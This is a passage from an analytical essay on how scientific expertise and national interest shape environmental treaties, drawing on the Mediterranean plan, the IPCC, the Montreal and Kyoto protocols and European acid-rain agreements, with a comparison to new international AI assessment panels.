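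At first, governments did not know how much pollution there was or where it came from. Many officials were thinking of oil from tankers. Several developing countries on the southern shore suspected that pollution controls would hold back their industries, and Algeria was openly hostile. UNEP staff and a network of marine scientists and ecologists wanted a much broader plan that also covered factories, sewage and rivers.

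UNEP paid for monitoring and gave instruments and training to laboratories around the Mediterranean, so southern governments could get data from their own scientists rather than French ones. The surveys indicated that most of the pollution came from land. In 1980 governments signed a protocol on land-based sources, which affected their domestic industries far more than a rule about tankers would have.

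The book's main evidence is a comparison between countries. Governments in which ecologists had gained posts supported the plan more consistently and adopted stronger controls at home. Algeria went from opposing the plan to supporting it after ecologists became established in its environmental administration.

That is the right sort of comparison, but it doesn't show which caused which, because a government already worried about pollution is more likely to appoint ecologists. UNEP's money also gave laboratories and ministries a reason to take part whatever they believed. Haas acknowledges that some of the natural scientists were allies who shared the ecologists' research interests but not all their values. The network was therefore looser than the four-part definition suggests.

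Experts may also influence a treaty without affecting the sea itself. Costa finds that the region has many grand commitments but that action falls far short of them. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett separate the creation of the plan from its later operation, and set out to test whether a theory meant to explain the first also explains the second.

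Later researchers could have done more to settle these doubts. Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer, in *Still Saving the Mediterranean*, report that scholars now apply the idea at every scale from local to global and to many subjects besides the environment. But Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most studies had looked only at groups of scientists, and usually at one case each. Researchers who study one successful case learn little about networks that agreed just as firmly but had no influence.

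### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Networks of experts who agree often publish their conclusions in a formal assessment, and some assessments affect policy far more than others. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) examined why and concluded that potential users must see three qualities in an assessment for it to have influence.

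Salience means users find the assessment relevant to a decision they face. *Designing effective assessments*, Eckley's report on a 2001 workshop in Copenhagen, gives the example of an official who must decide whether to regulate power stations and receives a study of how pollutants travel through the air. Credibility means users find the assessment technically believable. They may doubt it if a model leaves out an important process, or trust it because they know the laboratory. Legitimacy means they think the process was fair and considered their concerns. Poorer countries have sometimes questioned "global" assessments because they felt nobody had asked for their views.

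These are judgements that people make about an assessment, so they can differ between audiences. An atmospheric chemist and an Indian energy official may read the same report and disagree about all three.

In the first of two rounds, the researchers, based mainly at Harvard, compared assessments that seemed to have had a lot of influence with others that seemed to have had very little. In almost every case, the report itself mattered less than the long process around it, in which scientists, officials and other interested people argued about the questions and the data. The researchers had expected most of the difference to come from the content of the reports and from the links between the people who conducted an assessment and the people who used it. They also found that credibility alone was not enough to make an assessment influential.

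They then went back to the cases to look at salience and legitimacy too, and added new ones to see how global knowledge reaches local users. The resulting book contains nine case studies, several of which compare audiences:

- Frank Biermann asked why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries.
- Liliana Andonova compared Polish and Bulgarian responses to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned. She traced the difference to how the assessors had worked, from collecting the data to writing the final report.
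- Anthony Patt studied farmers in Zimbabwe, some of whom used forecasts based on El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, to decide what to plant, while others ignored them.
- Stacy VanDeveer found that assessments of acid rain became more influential in Central and Eastern Europe largely because politics there had changed. The assessments themselves had changed much less.

VanDeveer's result is a problem for anyone who hopes to make assessments more influential by designing them better. Wendy Torrance reached a similar conclusion about a 1985 assessment from Villach, Austria, which transformed the politics of climate change after earlier assessments had failed to. She attributed its influence to political context as well as content. Clark and colleagues accept this. They think an assessment needs a minimum level of all three qualities to have influence, but may still have none after reaching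 it.

Improving one of the three qualities can also weaken another. Suppose that a panel of chemists adds government reviewers. Ministries that had no part in the first draft may now regard the report as fair, and the reviewers may steer it towards questions that ministries need to answer. But other scientists may wonder whether the officials' comments softened the findings. If the chemists keep officials out, they protect their credibility with colleagues but risk writing a report that no ministry asked for or feels bound by. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, treat rules about who takes part and what the assessment covers as the main way to manage these tensions.

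Assessors face a similar choice about scope. The preface to Eckley's report describes an assessment of acid pollution in Europe in which cutting the pollution looked much more expensive if the assessors left out the benefits for climate policy. Including those benefits makes the result more useful to a finance ministry, but it also combines well-tested physics with much more speculative scenarios, so a physicist may trust the whole assessment less.

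### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC gives governments an unusually large part in its work. Its members are 195 governments, and scientists write its reports in four stages.

1. **Scoping.** Experts whom governments and observer organisations have nominated draft an outline. The member governments then amend and approve it.
2. **Author selection.** Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among the nominees for expertise, range of views, and balance between regions and sexes.
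3. **Drafting and review.** The authors assess published research and do no new studies of their own. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Governments comment once more on the summary. The authors must respond to each comment on the drafts, and review editors check that they do. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.
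4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line in a meeting with the authors, and have to reach consensus on every sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. Delegates accept the chapters themselves without editing each line.

This work makes the result hard for governments to dismiss. Delegates from oil exporters and from islands threatened by rising seas have agreed to the same sentences, and their governments can hold one another to the text when they meet in the climate negotiations.

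Approving a scientific summary does not fully commit governments to it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Having approved the findings, they would have found it difficult to challenge them line by line, and instead declined to treat them as a basis for policy.

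The process is slow. Governments approved the outline of the 2021 report in September 2017, almost four years before publication, and the authors could not use research that journals accepted after January 2021. Climate scientists can tolerate the delay because a few months of new papers seldom overturn the main conclusions.

Approval by consensus also favours cautious wording. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe human influence on the climate before settling on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed several graphs from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because some governments feared that negotiators would use the graphs to assign responsibility. The information remained in the underlying report, which far fewer officials read. In the Harvard researchers' terms, the governments gave up some salience to keep the summary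 legitimate to all of them.

### Two assessments of AI

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

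More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, CADE reports in *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel*. The Secretary-General proposed forty of them as its members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* includes two members each from Germany and the United States, and others from Senegal, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

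The panel publishes a report every year and can issue shorter thematic briefs. Governments do not approve the text. This timetable lets the panel discuss models still in use, whereas a four-year process would describe systems that companies had long since replaced.

The other main assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. About thirty countries and several international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel. The panel's members comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what to include. They published an interim version within about six months, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, and short updates in between.

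| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Governments and observers nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them | Secretary-General proposes members after an open call; General Assembly appoints them | A chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers |
| Governments' control of the text | They comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | No approval | Their nominees comment; the writers decide |
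| Timetable | A full set of reports every five to eight years | Yearly reports and thematic briefs | Roughly yearly reports and short updates |

Developing countries generally wanted governments to have more influence over the UN panel, while countries of the Global North wanted the scientists to keep more distance from governments. Both positions make sense under the three criteria. A country with few AI researchers and no large AI company has little chance of shaping an assessment through its scientists, so its diplomats may be its best way to draw attention to issues such as the quality of AI systems in its languages. India's cool response to earlier environmental assessments suggests that such a country may ignore a report it had no say in. Northern governments could cite the IPCC's deleted graphs as an example of how diplomats change a scientific text.

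Northern governments also had less to lose from keeping diplomats out, since more of the world's leading AI researchers already work in their countries. Southern governments may therefore see a rule that northern governments regard as protecting science as an advantage for the North.

The final design gives governments a say in choosing the panel's members but not in its findings. This should help the panel write plainly and quickly. But because governments do not approve the text of its reports, a government that dislikes a conclusion can reject it more easily than it could reject an IPCC summary.

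Some members of the panel work for AI companies. They may know things about new models that outsiders can learn only months later, if at all, so a panel without them could miss important evidence. Readers may still wonder whether an employee would endorse a finding that could make the employer lose a product. CADE notes that all forty members serve in a personal capacity, independently of governments, companies and institutions. Under that rule, an employer may not give a member instructions, but it still pays the member's salary. Haas's example of the industry scientists who kept to their conclusions about ozone suggests that such people can be independent, but it doesn't show how often they are.

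Neither group of AI experts is automatically an epistemic community. The UN chose the forty members of its panel for balance across regions and professions, which makes them less likely to share a policy aim. AI researchers also disagree about how likely some of the most serious risks are. Such a panel can tell governments where experts agree and disagree, but according to Haas's theory, it should have less power to change what governments want than a close-knit network that agrees on the problem and how to solve it.

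### Whether the three criteria can be measured

A sceptic could reply that salience, credibility and legitimacy are just other names for success, and the researchers' method gives some grounds for this suspicion. Eckley says that the Harvard project never settled on a definition of an effective assessment. Its researchers looked at assessments that had failed to influence policy, asked why, and sorted the reasons into three groups. Ministers may call a report unfair because they ignored it, or sound because they acted on it, in which case their opinion of the report cannot explain their decision.

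Comparing countries that received the same report helps a little. If they respond differently, the report's content cannot be the whole explanation, and researchers can look for differences in who took part and who felt left out. These differences are on record, so researchers do not have to rely on what a minister says later. However, the countries usually differ in other ways too. India, for example, had less say than rich countries in the global climate assessments, but it also had more to fear from limits on coal.

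The idea of a minimum level is harder to defend, because nobody has said where the minimum lies. A government that acted on an assessment it considered unfair should be a counterexample to the theory, but a defender can always answer that the assessment was fair enough. Clark and colleagues describe their work as exploring propositions for others to test, which fairly reflects the strength of the evidence. Later users have mostly applied the framework to the design of advisory bodies. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, describes a study of committees that uses the criteria under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

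A better test would record officials' judgements of a scientific assessment before their governments decide how to respond to it. The UN panel is new enough to make this possible. Researchers could ask officials in twenty or thirty countries how relevant, believable and fair they find its reports, then see whether the answers predict which governments act, after accounting for differences in cost and domestic politics.

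## The view that national costs and benefits decide

Every delegation at the ozone talks had access to the same science, yet the United States pressed for deep cuts in CFCs while the European Community and Japan resisted them. One explanation is that each government weighed the costs and benefits to its own country and reached a different conclusion. On this view, a scientific finding matters only if it changes what a government expects to gain or lose. Supporters of this view can accept Haas's idea that experts help governments discover their interests, but they expect a government that knows its interests to follow them whatever the experts recommend. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) argues that neither skilled negotiators nor an active epistemic community can produce a treaty that nearly every country joins unless the payoffs are right.

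### When it pays to act

Suppose there are N similar countries. Acting against a hazard costs a country c, and each country's action brings a benefit b to every country, including itself, because they all share the atmosphere. A country that acts alone gains b and pays c. If they all act, each one gains Nb and still pays c.

- If b is greater than c, a country should act even if no other country does.
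- If c lies between b and Nb, acting alone loses money, but every country gains if they all act.
- If c is greater than Nb, even joint action costs more than it is worth.

Suppose each of ten countries can act at a cost of $5 billion, and each country that acts brings all ten a benefit, b, of $8 billion apiece. A country that acts alone comes out $3 billion ahead. It would be $75 billion ahead if all ten acted, but it has a reason to act even if the others don't.

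If b is only $2 billion, a country that acts alone loses $3 billion. If all ten act, each spends $5 billion and gets $20 billion in benefits, a net gain of $15 billion. However, a country that stays out while the other nine act gets $18 billion and spends nothing. Each country does better by not acting, so without an agreement nobody acts, and all ten are worse off than if they had all acted. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

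A treaty may solve only part of the problem, because no country has to join. In Barrett's model, with b at $2 billion, three countries can sustain a treaty, since each spends $5 billion and gains $6 billion. If one left, the other two would gain only $4 billion each and would abandon the treaty, so no member benefits from leaving. A fourth country gains $6 billion without paying anything but would net only $3 billion if it joined, so the treaty stops at three of the ten countries.

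All ten countries would join only if one country's leaving would make the other nine give up, which requires a much smaller b. If b were $0.55 billion, nine members would gain $4.95 billion each, less than the $5 billion each would spend, so they would not act. With all ten inside, each would gain $5.5 billion, only $0.5 billion more than its cost. Barrett concludes that a treaty can hold nearly every country only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

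The Montreal Protocol looks like a counterexample because its membership is nearly universal and its benefits were enormous. Barrett argues that the benefits so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs on its own, so the treaty only had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside it. This argument is hard to reconcile with the European Community's behaviour in 1987, unless its governments had misjudged their own interests.

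### The American figures for Montreal and Kyoto

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this reasoning to explain why the United States led the ozone negotiations and later rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The table gives the costs and benefits to the United States alone, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for ozone and 1990 dollars for Kyoto).

| | Benefit | Cost | Net |
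|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with the other parties | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with the other parties | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these numbers, the United States had good reason to cut CFCs on its own, but it stood to lose under Kyoto even if every party complied. Sunstein still thinks that a climate treaty that included developing countries and worldwide emissions trading would benefit the world.

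The ozone figures came from the EPA, and Sunstein took them from a book by Barrett. The Kyoto figures came from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Their cost estimate of $325 billion assumes that industrial countries can trade emission permits with one another. With worldwide trading the cost fell to $91 billion, and with no trading it rose to $852 billion. They expected very little benefit, because the treaty did not limit developing countries' emissions and required only modest cuts from the rest. They estimated that the treaty would make the world 0.03°C cooler in 2100 than it would be without it.

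Most of the estimated benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from the disease by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC production fell by half. To compare those lives with the cost to industry, analysts had to give each death avoided a dollar value. Since most of the deaths were far in the future, they also had to choose a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting. A $1 million benefit a century away is worth about $370,000 today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, but less than $8,000 at 5 per cent. The analysts chose a fairly low rate. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, reports that officials recognised that valuing risk and weighing one generation against another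 raised ethical questions.

The period covered makes a big difference too. Sunstein also gives a rough estimate for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study that stops at 2060. It includes 333,500 avoided deaths, valued at about $1 million each. Total benefits are about $1.1 trillion and costs are $235 billion, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1, compared with about 170 to 1 in the EPA's estimate for the United States. The two estimates differ in other ways, but a large part of the American case rested on benefits to people not yet born.

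American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected the ozone layer to thin by 15.7 per cent by 2050 without controls and by 10.4 per cent if only the United States acted. By 2100 the losses would have been nearly the same, at 50 and 49 per cent, because other countries' production would have kept growing. The treaty would have held the loss to 1.2 per cent.

The countries that made most of the CFCs also had much to fear from ozone loss, since they were far from the equator and many of their people had light skin. With climate change, the largest emitters per person are rich countries at high latitudes, but the worst damage will probably fall on poorer countries nearer the equator, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out.

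Sunstein finds self-interest even among Kyoto's supporters. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level after economic collapse had already cut them to 70 per cent of that level, which left it with unused permits to sell. Britain, which had resisted CFC controls, accepted a Kyoto target when its emissions were already 5 per cent below the 1990 level.

### Predicting which governments will push

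In *National Self-interest* (2002), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta tried to predict the positions of many governments at once. They sorted countries by how badly the hazard would damage them and by their abatement cost, or what they would have to pay to reduce the hazard.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
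| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers should demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with the other two types somewhere between. A country can change type. When substitutes make abatement cheaper, a dragger should become more willing to accept strict rules. New evidence of damage can have a similar effect. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s because it learned how badly its own forests had suffered.

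Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that their predictions largely held for ozone. West Germany, classed as a dragger, and the United States, classed as an intermediate, were exceptions because both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. The United States fits the predictions especially poorly, because it led the talks and, on Sunstein's figures, its costs were trivial. The grid ranks countries against one another, so a country's abatement cost can be high by international standards and still be tiny compared with the benefit.

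The grid predicted countries' behaviour less well for acid rain. Under the European agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, only the pushers behaved as predicted, while most countries of the other three types did little. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, also found that countries behaved differently over sulphur than over CFCs, and attributed the difference to geography. CFCs harm the ozone layer wherever they are emitted, whereas sulphur falls more heavily on some places than on others. The simple arithmetic, which gives every country the same benefit b, therefore describes acid rain poorly.

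Rowlands used the grid to predict 24 countries' positions on climate change and got 11 right. Random guesses among the three possible responses would have got about eight. Kawashima's interviews in five industrial countries suggest that one factor the grid missed was political leadership. Interviewees in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan thought that individual political leaders had been decisive and had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on damage or cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that they meant the grid only as a first approximation, and that anyone who adds more factors should show how much they improve the predictions.

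### Making it costly to stay out

Negotiators can change some of the national costs and benefits treated as fixed so far. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its ban on CFC trade with non-members.

In the example of the ten countries, joining costs a country $5 billion and brings it a benefit of $2 billion, leaving it $3 billion worse off before counting trade. Now suppose that trade with each other country is worth $1 billion, and that a ban stops members and non-members from trading. If three of the other nine have joined, a country that joins would keep its trade with those three but lose its trade with the other six, so it stays out. If seven have joined, it would keep seven trading partners and lose two. Its trade would then be worth $5 billion more than if it stayed out, which more than covers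 the $3 billion loss.

This creates a tipping point. Inside Climate News's *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the refrigerant market open to outsiders shrank with each new member until the rest had little choice but to join. Reaching that point is difficult if the first countries to join bear all the cost. A minimum participation rule helps because the treaty binds no country until enough have ratified it. In the example, a treaty that took effect with eight members would be safe for all eight. Barrett suspects that most such rules coordinate countries in this way but do not themselves stop free-riding.

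A threat to cut off trade also has to be believable. Members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reason to carry it out, because the ban would prevent leakage, the economists' term for CFC factories moving to countries without controls. Barrett says that the threat was enough and that members never had to impose the ban. Poorer countries faced the same threat but could also receive payments from the Multilateral Fund.

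Kyoto had a minimum participation rule but no trade ban. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. But it could insist on a generous limit for that period before agreeing to join, or exceed its limit again. Canada ratified the protocol, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its limit.

Barrett doubts that governments could simply add Montreal's trade ban to a climate treaty. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator containing CFCs, but they can't tell by inspecting a steel beam how much carbon dioxide was emitted to make it, because that depends on how the factory got its electricity. Even in the ozone case, experts decided that a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them would be unworkable, and governments never adopted one.

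### Whether the numbers persuaded Reagan

The cost-benefit view is more convincing if officials looked at costs and benefits before they decided, as they did in the ozone case. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes a May 1987 memo by the president's economists, the Council of Economic Advisers. The council estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 per cent cut would avoid 992,900 deaths in the United States, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 100 to 1. A further cut of 30 per cent would avoid another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worth its cost. These estimates left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all benefits unrelated to health. The council's estimate of deaths avoided was about a fifth of the EPA's, so the case for controls did not depend on the higher number.

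The memo arrived during a dispute over the American position, which Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, and officials in several other agencies wanted to weaken. The Council had been sceptical at first, which probably made its conclusion more persuasive. Reagan met the rival officials on 18 June and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

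Nobody has found a record of what changed his mind. The Archive infers that the economic analysis must have played a major role. Benedick thought it had swayed undecided officials, but gave the main credit for the outcome to George Shultz, the Secretary of State. The State Department argued, among other things, that if the talks failed, American courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs anyway, leaving American companies with controls that their foreign competitors did not face. This argument appealed to national interest, but it would have been just as strong if the estimate of cancer deaths had been far lower.

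In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, a guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s blog, Grundmann (2012) rejects Sunstein's account outright. Grundmann argues that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive and that the treaty came about despite the Reagan White House's long resistance. Scientists, officials in several agencies and UNEP formed a coalition for strict controls. American manufacturers wanted European rivals to face the same rules, and the European Community softened its position after Greens entered the German parliament.

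The order of events partly supports Grundmann. The United States was already asking for deep cuts when the Council wrote its memo. The memo therefore cannot explain why the country took that position, but it may well have helped to prevent a retreat. DeCanio concludes that economic arguments played a significant part in the decision.

Sunstein's broader reply is that politicians need only a rough sense of a treaty's costs and benefits, and that consumers and senators had one too. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any decision fits a rough sense of costs and benefits if a historian infers that sense from the decision itself.

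### Objections to national totals

In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, Daniel Magraw, an American official for most of the 1990s, doubts that anyone could have calculated Kyoto's costs and benefits. He points out that nobody knew how likely a catastrophe such as a shutdown of the Gulf Stream was, or how to price the loss of a culture. Kyoto was also meant to be the first of several treaties, and developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich ones showed that they would cut their own emissions. A calculation for Kyoto alone leaves out whatever later treaties might have achieved.

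Magraw adds that no generally accepted calculation guided American policy at the time. Congress was hostile to regulation, the Bush administration had close ties to the oil industry, and the Senate was reluctant to approve any environmental treaty. The title comes from the answer George W. Bush reportedly gave when one of Magraw's staff asked him why he would not sign up to Kyoto.

Sunstein can answer the complaint about method, because officials may act on an estimate even if it is wrong. The complaint about motive is harder to answer. Magraw accepts that countries join treaties when they expect to gain more than they lose, as long as "gain" covers more than money. If it also covers reputation, conscience and what a president thinks is cool, the theory predicts little.

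Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Terry Dinan, its adviser on climate, are more sympathetic. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, they agree that perceived costs and benefits matter, but argue that Sunstein's remedy would make the treaty look even worse to the Senate. Giving China enough emission permits to win its support would transfer income from the United States to China.

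They also object to how the damage estimates treat catastrophe. Nordhaus and Boyer converted the chance of a catastrophe into a smaller, certain loss, so that a 2 per cent chance of losing a quarter of the world's income counts as a certain loss of 0.5 per cent. Few householders treat the risk of fire that way, and Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments could treat emission cuts as insurance. A government that did so might accept a much higher cost than the standard estimates justify.

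The law professor Jonathan Adler questions whether total national costs and benefits explain much. In *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a Volokh Conspiracy post about a companion paper by Sunstein, he argues that groups with a lot at stake often get their way to the detriment of everyone else. Even if a carbon tax replaced other taxes and did no harm to growth, the industries that would pay most would still organise against it and could probably stop it.

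British policy on ozone fits Adler's argument better than Sunstein's. Britons presumably had as much reason as Americans to want fewer skin cancers. But Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers, had great influence on the government, and CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency. British policy changed after the company saw that it could make money from substitutes. In the United States, both the national balance of costs and benefits and the largest producer's interests favoured controls by 1987, so the American case cannot show which mattered more.

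### National damage and priced options

If governments respond even roughly to national costs and benefits, a global estimate of harm will not be enough to make them act. They need to know what the hazard would do to their own country, what each available measure would cost, and how much of the damage it would prevent. The Council's memo provided this information for two successive cuts in CFCs, so officials could judge whether the second was worth adding to the first. The EPA's figures also separated what the United States would gain by acting alone from what it would gain under a treaty. Adler's objection suggests also breaking the estimates down by industry, and Orszag and Dinan's suggests reporting the chance of catastrophe separately instead of including it in an average.

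Better national figures will not always lead to action. Orszag and Dinan reproduce estimates that warming of 2.5°C would cost India 4.93 per cent of its national income, Europe 2.83 per cent and the United States only 0.45 per cent, while Russia would gain slightly.

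## The view that governments act on what they can count

According to the view that governments act on what they can count, they act on hazards that have a quantity they can write into a rule and neglect other hazards, even worse ones. A government can lack such a quantity even after concluding that a hazard will cost it more than the remedy.

### Counting the forest

The political scientist James C. Scott made legibility a central idea in the study of government. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argues that early modern rulers knew very little about their subjects' land, harvests or wealth. Local measures served local purposes, and an official in the capital could not add them together. An Irish family might describe a holding as a "farm of one cow", which told them whether they could live on it. A pint held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil.

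States therefore imposed standard weights and measures, land registers and permanent surnames. Scott compares these to abridged maps that show only the part of society that interests the official. These tools helped governments tax and conscript people, and also made public-health measures and relief for the poor possible.

Forestry is Scott's main example. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood. Villagers used the forests for grazing, thatch, medicine and much else, but the crown cared mainly about the yearly income from timber. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann found a way to estimate it. Assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree, and marked every tree with the nail for its size. They then counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot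 contained. Mathematicians calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size would yield, and foresters could then use tables to estimate the timber in a whole forest.

The foresters then planted forests that fitted the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. Crews with little training could manage these forests by following written rules, and the first crop was so profitable that other countries copied the method.

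The crown knew what it wanted from the forest before anyone counted the trees, so the example is good evidence that officials simplify what they have already decided to manage, but much weaker evidence that they will manage whatever can be counted.

### Numbers as protection

Officials also accept calculations that limit their own discretion. The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, attributes this to distrust. A panel of wise accountants might divide the tax burden more fairly than a tax code does, but taxpayers would soon suspect the panel of favouritism. A detailed code gives the tax office less room to favour anyone.

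Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law let the Corps build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. At first few people checked the sums, because the members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts. Then electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent people to the hearings to ask how the engineers had estimated freight, savings and interest rates. The companies seldom stopped a project, but the engineers had to explain their methods in detail.

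The Army Corps of Engineers had more trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control. But the agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory answers. They fought in public for more than a decade. To avoid more fights like this, officials moved towards uniform methods and recruited economists to apply them.

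Porter describes the economists' authority as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", since people accept the figures only because they think the economists are following rules. An agency that everyone trusts can rely on its own judgement, but a regulator who expects companies to sue and legislators to object is safer with a limit that anybody can check. If Porter is right, international bodies should have the greatest need for countable hazards, because they have so little authority over governments. They should also need to agree in advance on how to count, to avoid repeating the Kings River dispute.

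### One total for five gases

The Montreal negotiators did agree on a method in advance. They wanted to limit five CFCs that damage ozone to different degrees, so they gave each gas an ozone-depletion potential. This is the ozone loss from a tonne of the gas divided by the loss from a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has a potential of 1.0, while CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, has a potential of 0.8.

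Under the formula in UNEP's *Article 3*, a government multiplies the tonnes of each gas by its potential and adds up the results for each group of gases. Suppose that a country used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986:

(10,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 14,000 weighted tonnes

A limit of 50 per cent leaves the country 7,000 weighted tonnes a year, which it can divide between the two gases as it likes.

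| Choice | CFC-11 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Spare the electronics industry | 3,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Give up CFC-113 | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |

If electronics companies had no other solvent, the government could let them keep using CFCs and make the whole cut in foam and spray cans. It could not trade CFCs against halons, because halons were a separate group with their own limit.

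The treaty limited consumption of ozone-depleting substances rather than limiting emissions directly. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Governments could get those figures from a small number of chemical factories and from customs offices. To measure emissions, they would have had to track the gas into millions of refrigerators, where it might stay for years. The definition also leaves out gas inside finished products, so an imported refrigerator adds nothing to the importing country's total.

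Each government had to report its figures for 1986 within three months of joining, and could send estimates if it had no records. It then had to report every year, within nine months of the year's end.

### Acid rain and critical loads

A single total is a less useful measure for sulphur than for CFCs, because the harm from sulphur depends on where it lands. Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which can travel hundreds of kilometres before it reaches the ground as acid.

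In the Helsinki protocol of 1985, a group of European countries and Canada agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993 at the latest. The target was easy to understand and check, but nobody had derived it from the damage that sulphur caused. A tonne of sulphur from Britain might fall on thin Norwegian soil that could not neutralise it, while a tonne from southern Europe might fall on limestone and do little harm. Britain refused to sign and objected that the percentage and base year were arbitrary.

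For the next agreement, scientists started with the damage pollution does to ecosystems. They used critical loads. A critical load is the largest amount of a pollutant that, according to present knowledge, an ecosystem can receive each year without significant harm. A lake on granite has a low critical load for acid because granite neutralises acid very slowly. Scientists in each country used common methods to map critical loads for their own soils and lakes, and a centre in the Netherlands combined the maps.

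A computer model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) linked these maps to the power stations. Researchers built it in the 1980s at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, which had members from both sides of the Cold War. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate each country's sulphur emissions from the fuel it burns and the pollution controls it has fitted.
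2. Estimate how much of each country's sulphur lands in each square of a map of Europe.
3. Compare the total in each square with the critical load there.
4. Find the cheapest combination of national cuts that would bring every square down to a chosen target.

For one square, the second step comes down to a sum:

D = a₁E₁ + a₂E₂ + … + b

Here D is the sulphur that lands in the square, E₁ is the first country's emissions, and a₁ is how much each tonne of those emissions adds to D. The term b is background sulphur that the model cannot assign to any country.

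Suppose a grid square in Norway receives 2.0 grams of sulphur per square metre each year and has a critical load of 0.5 grams, leaving a gap of 1.5 grams. Negotiators thought closing all such gaps would cost too much, and worked from a plan to close them by 60 per cent. In this square, deposition would have to fall by 0.9 grams, to 1.1 grams.

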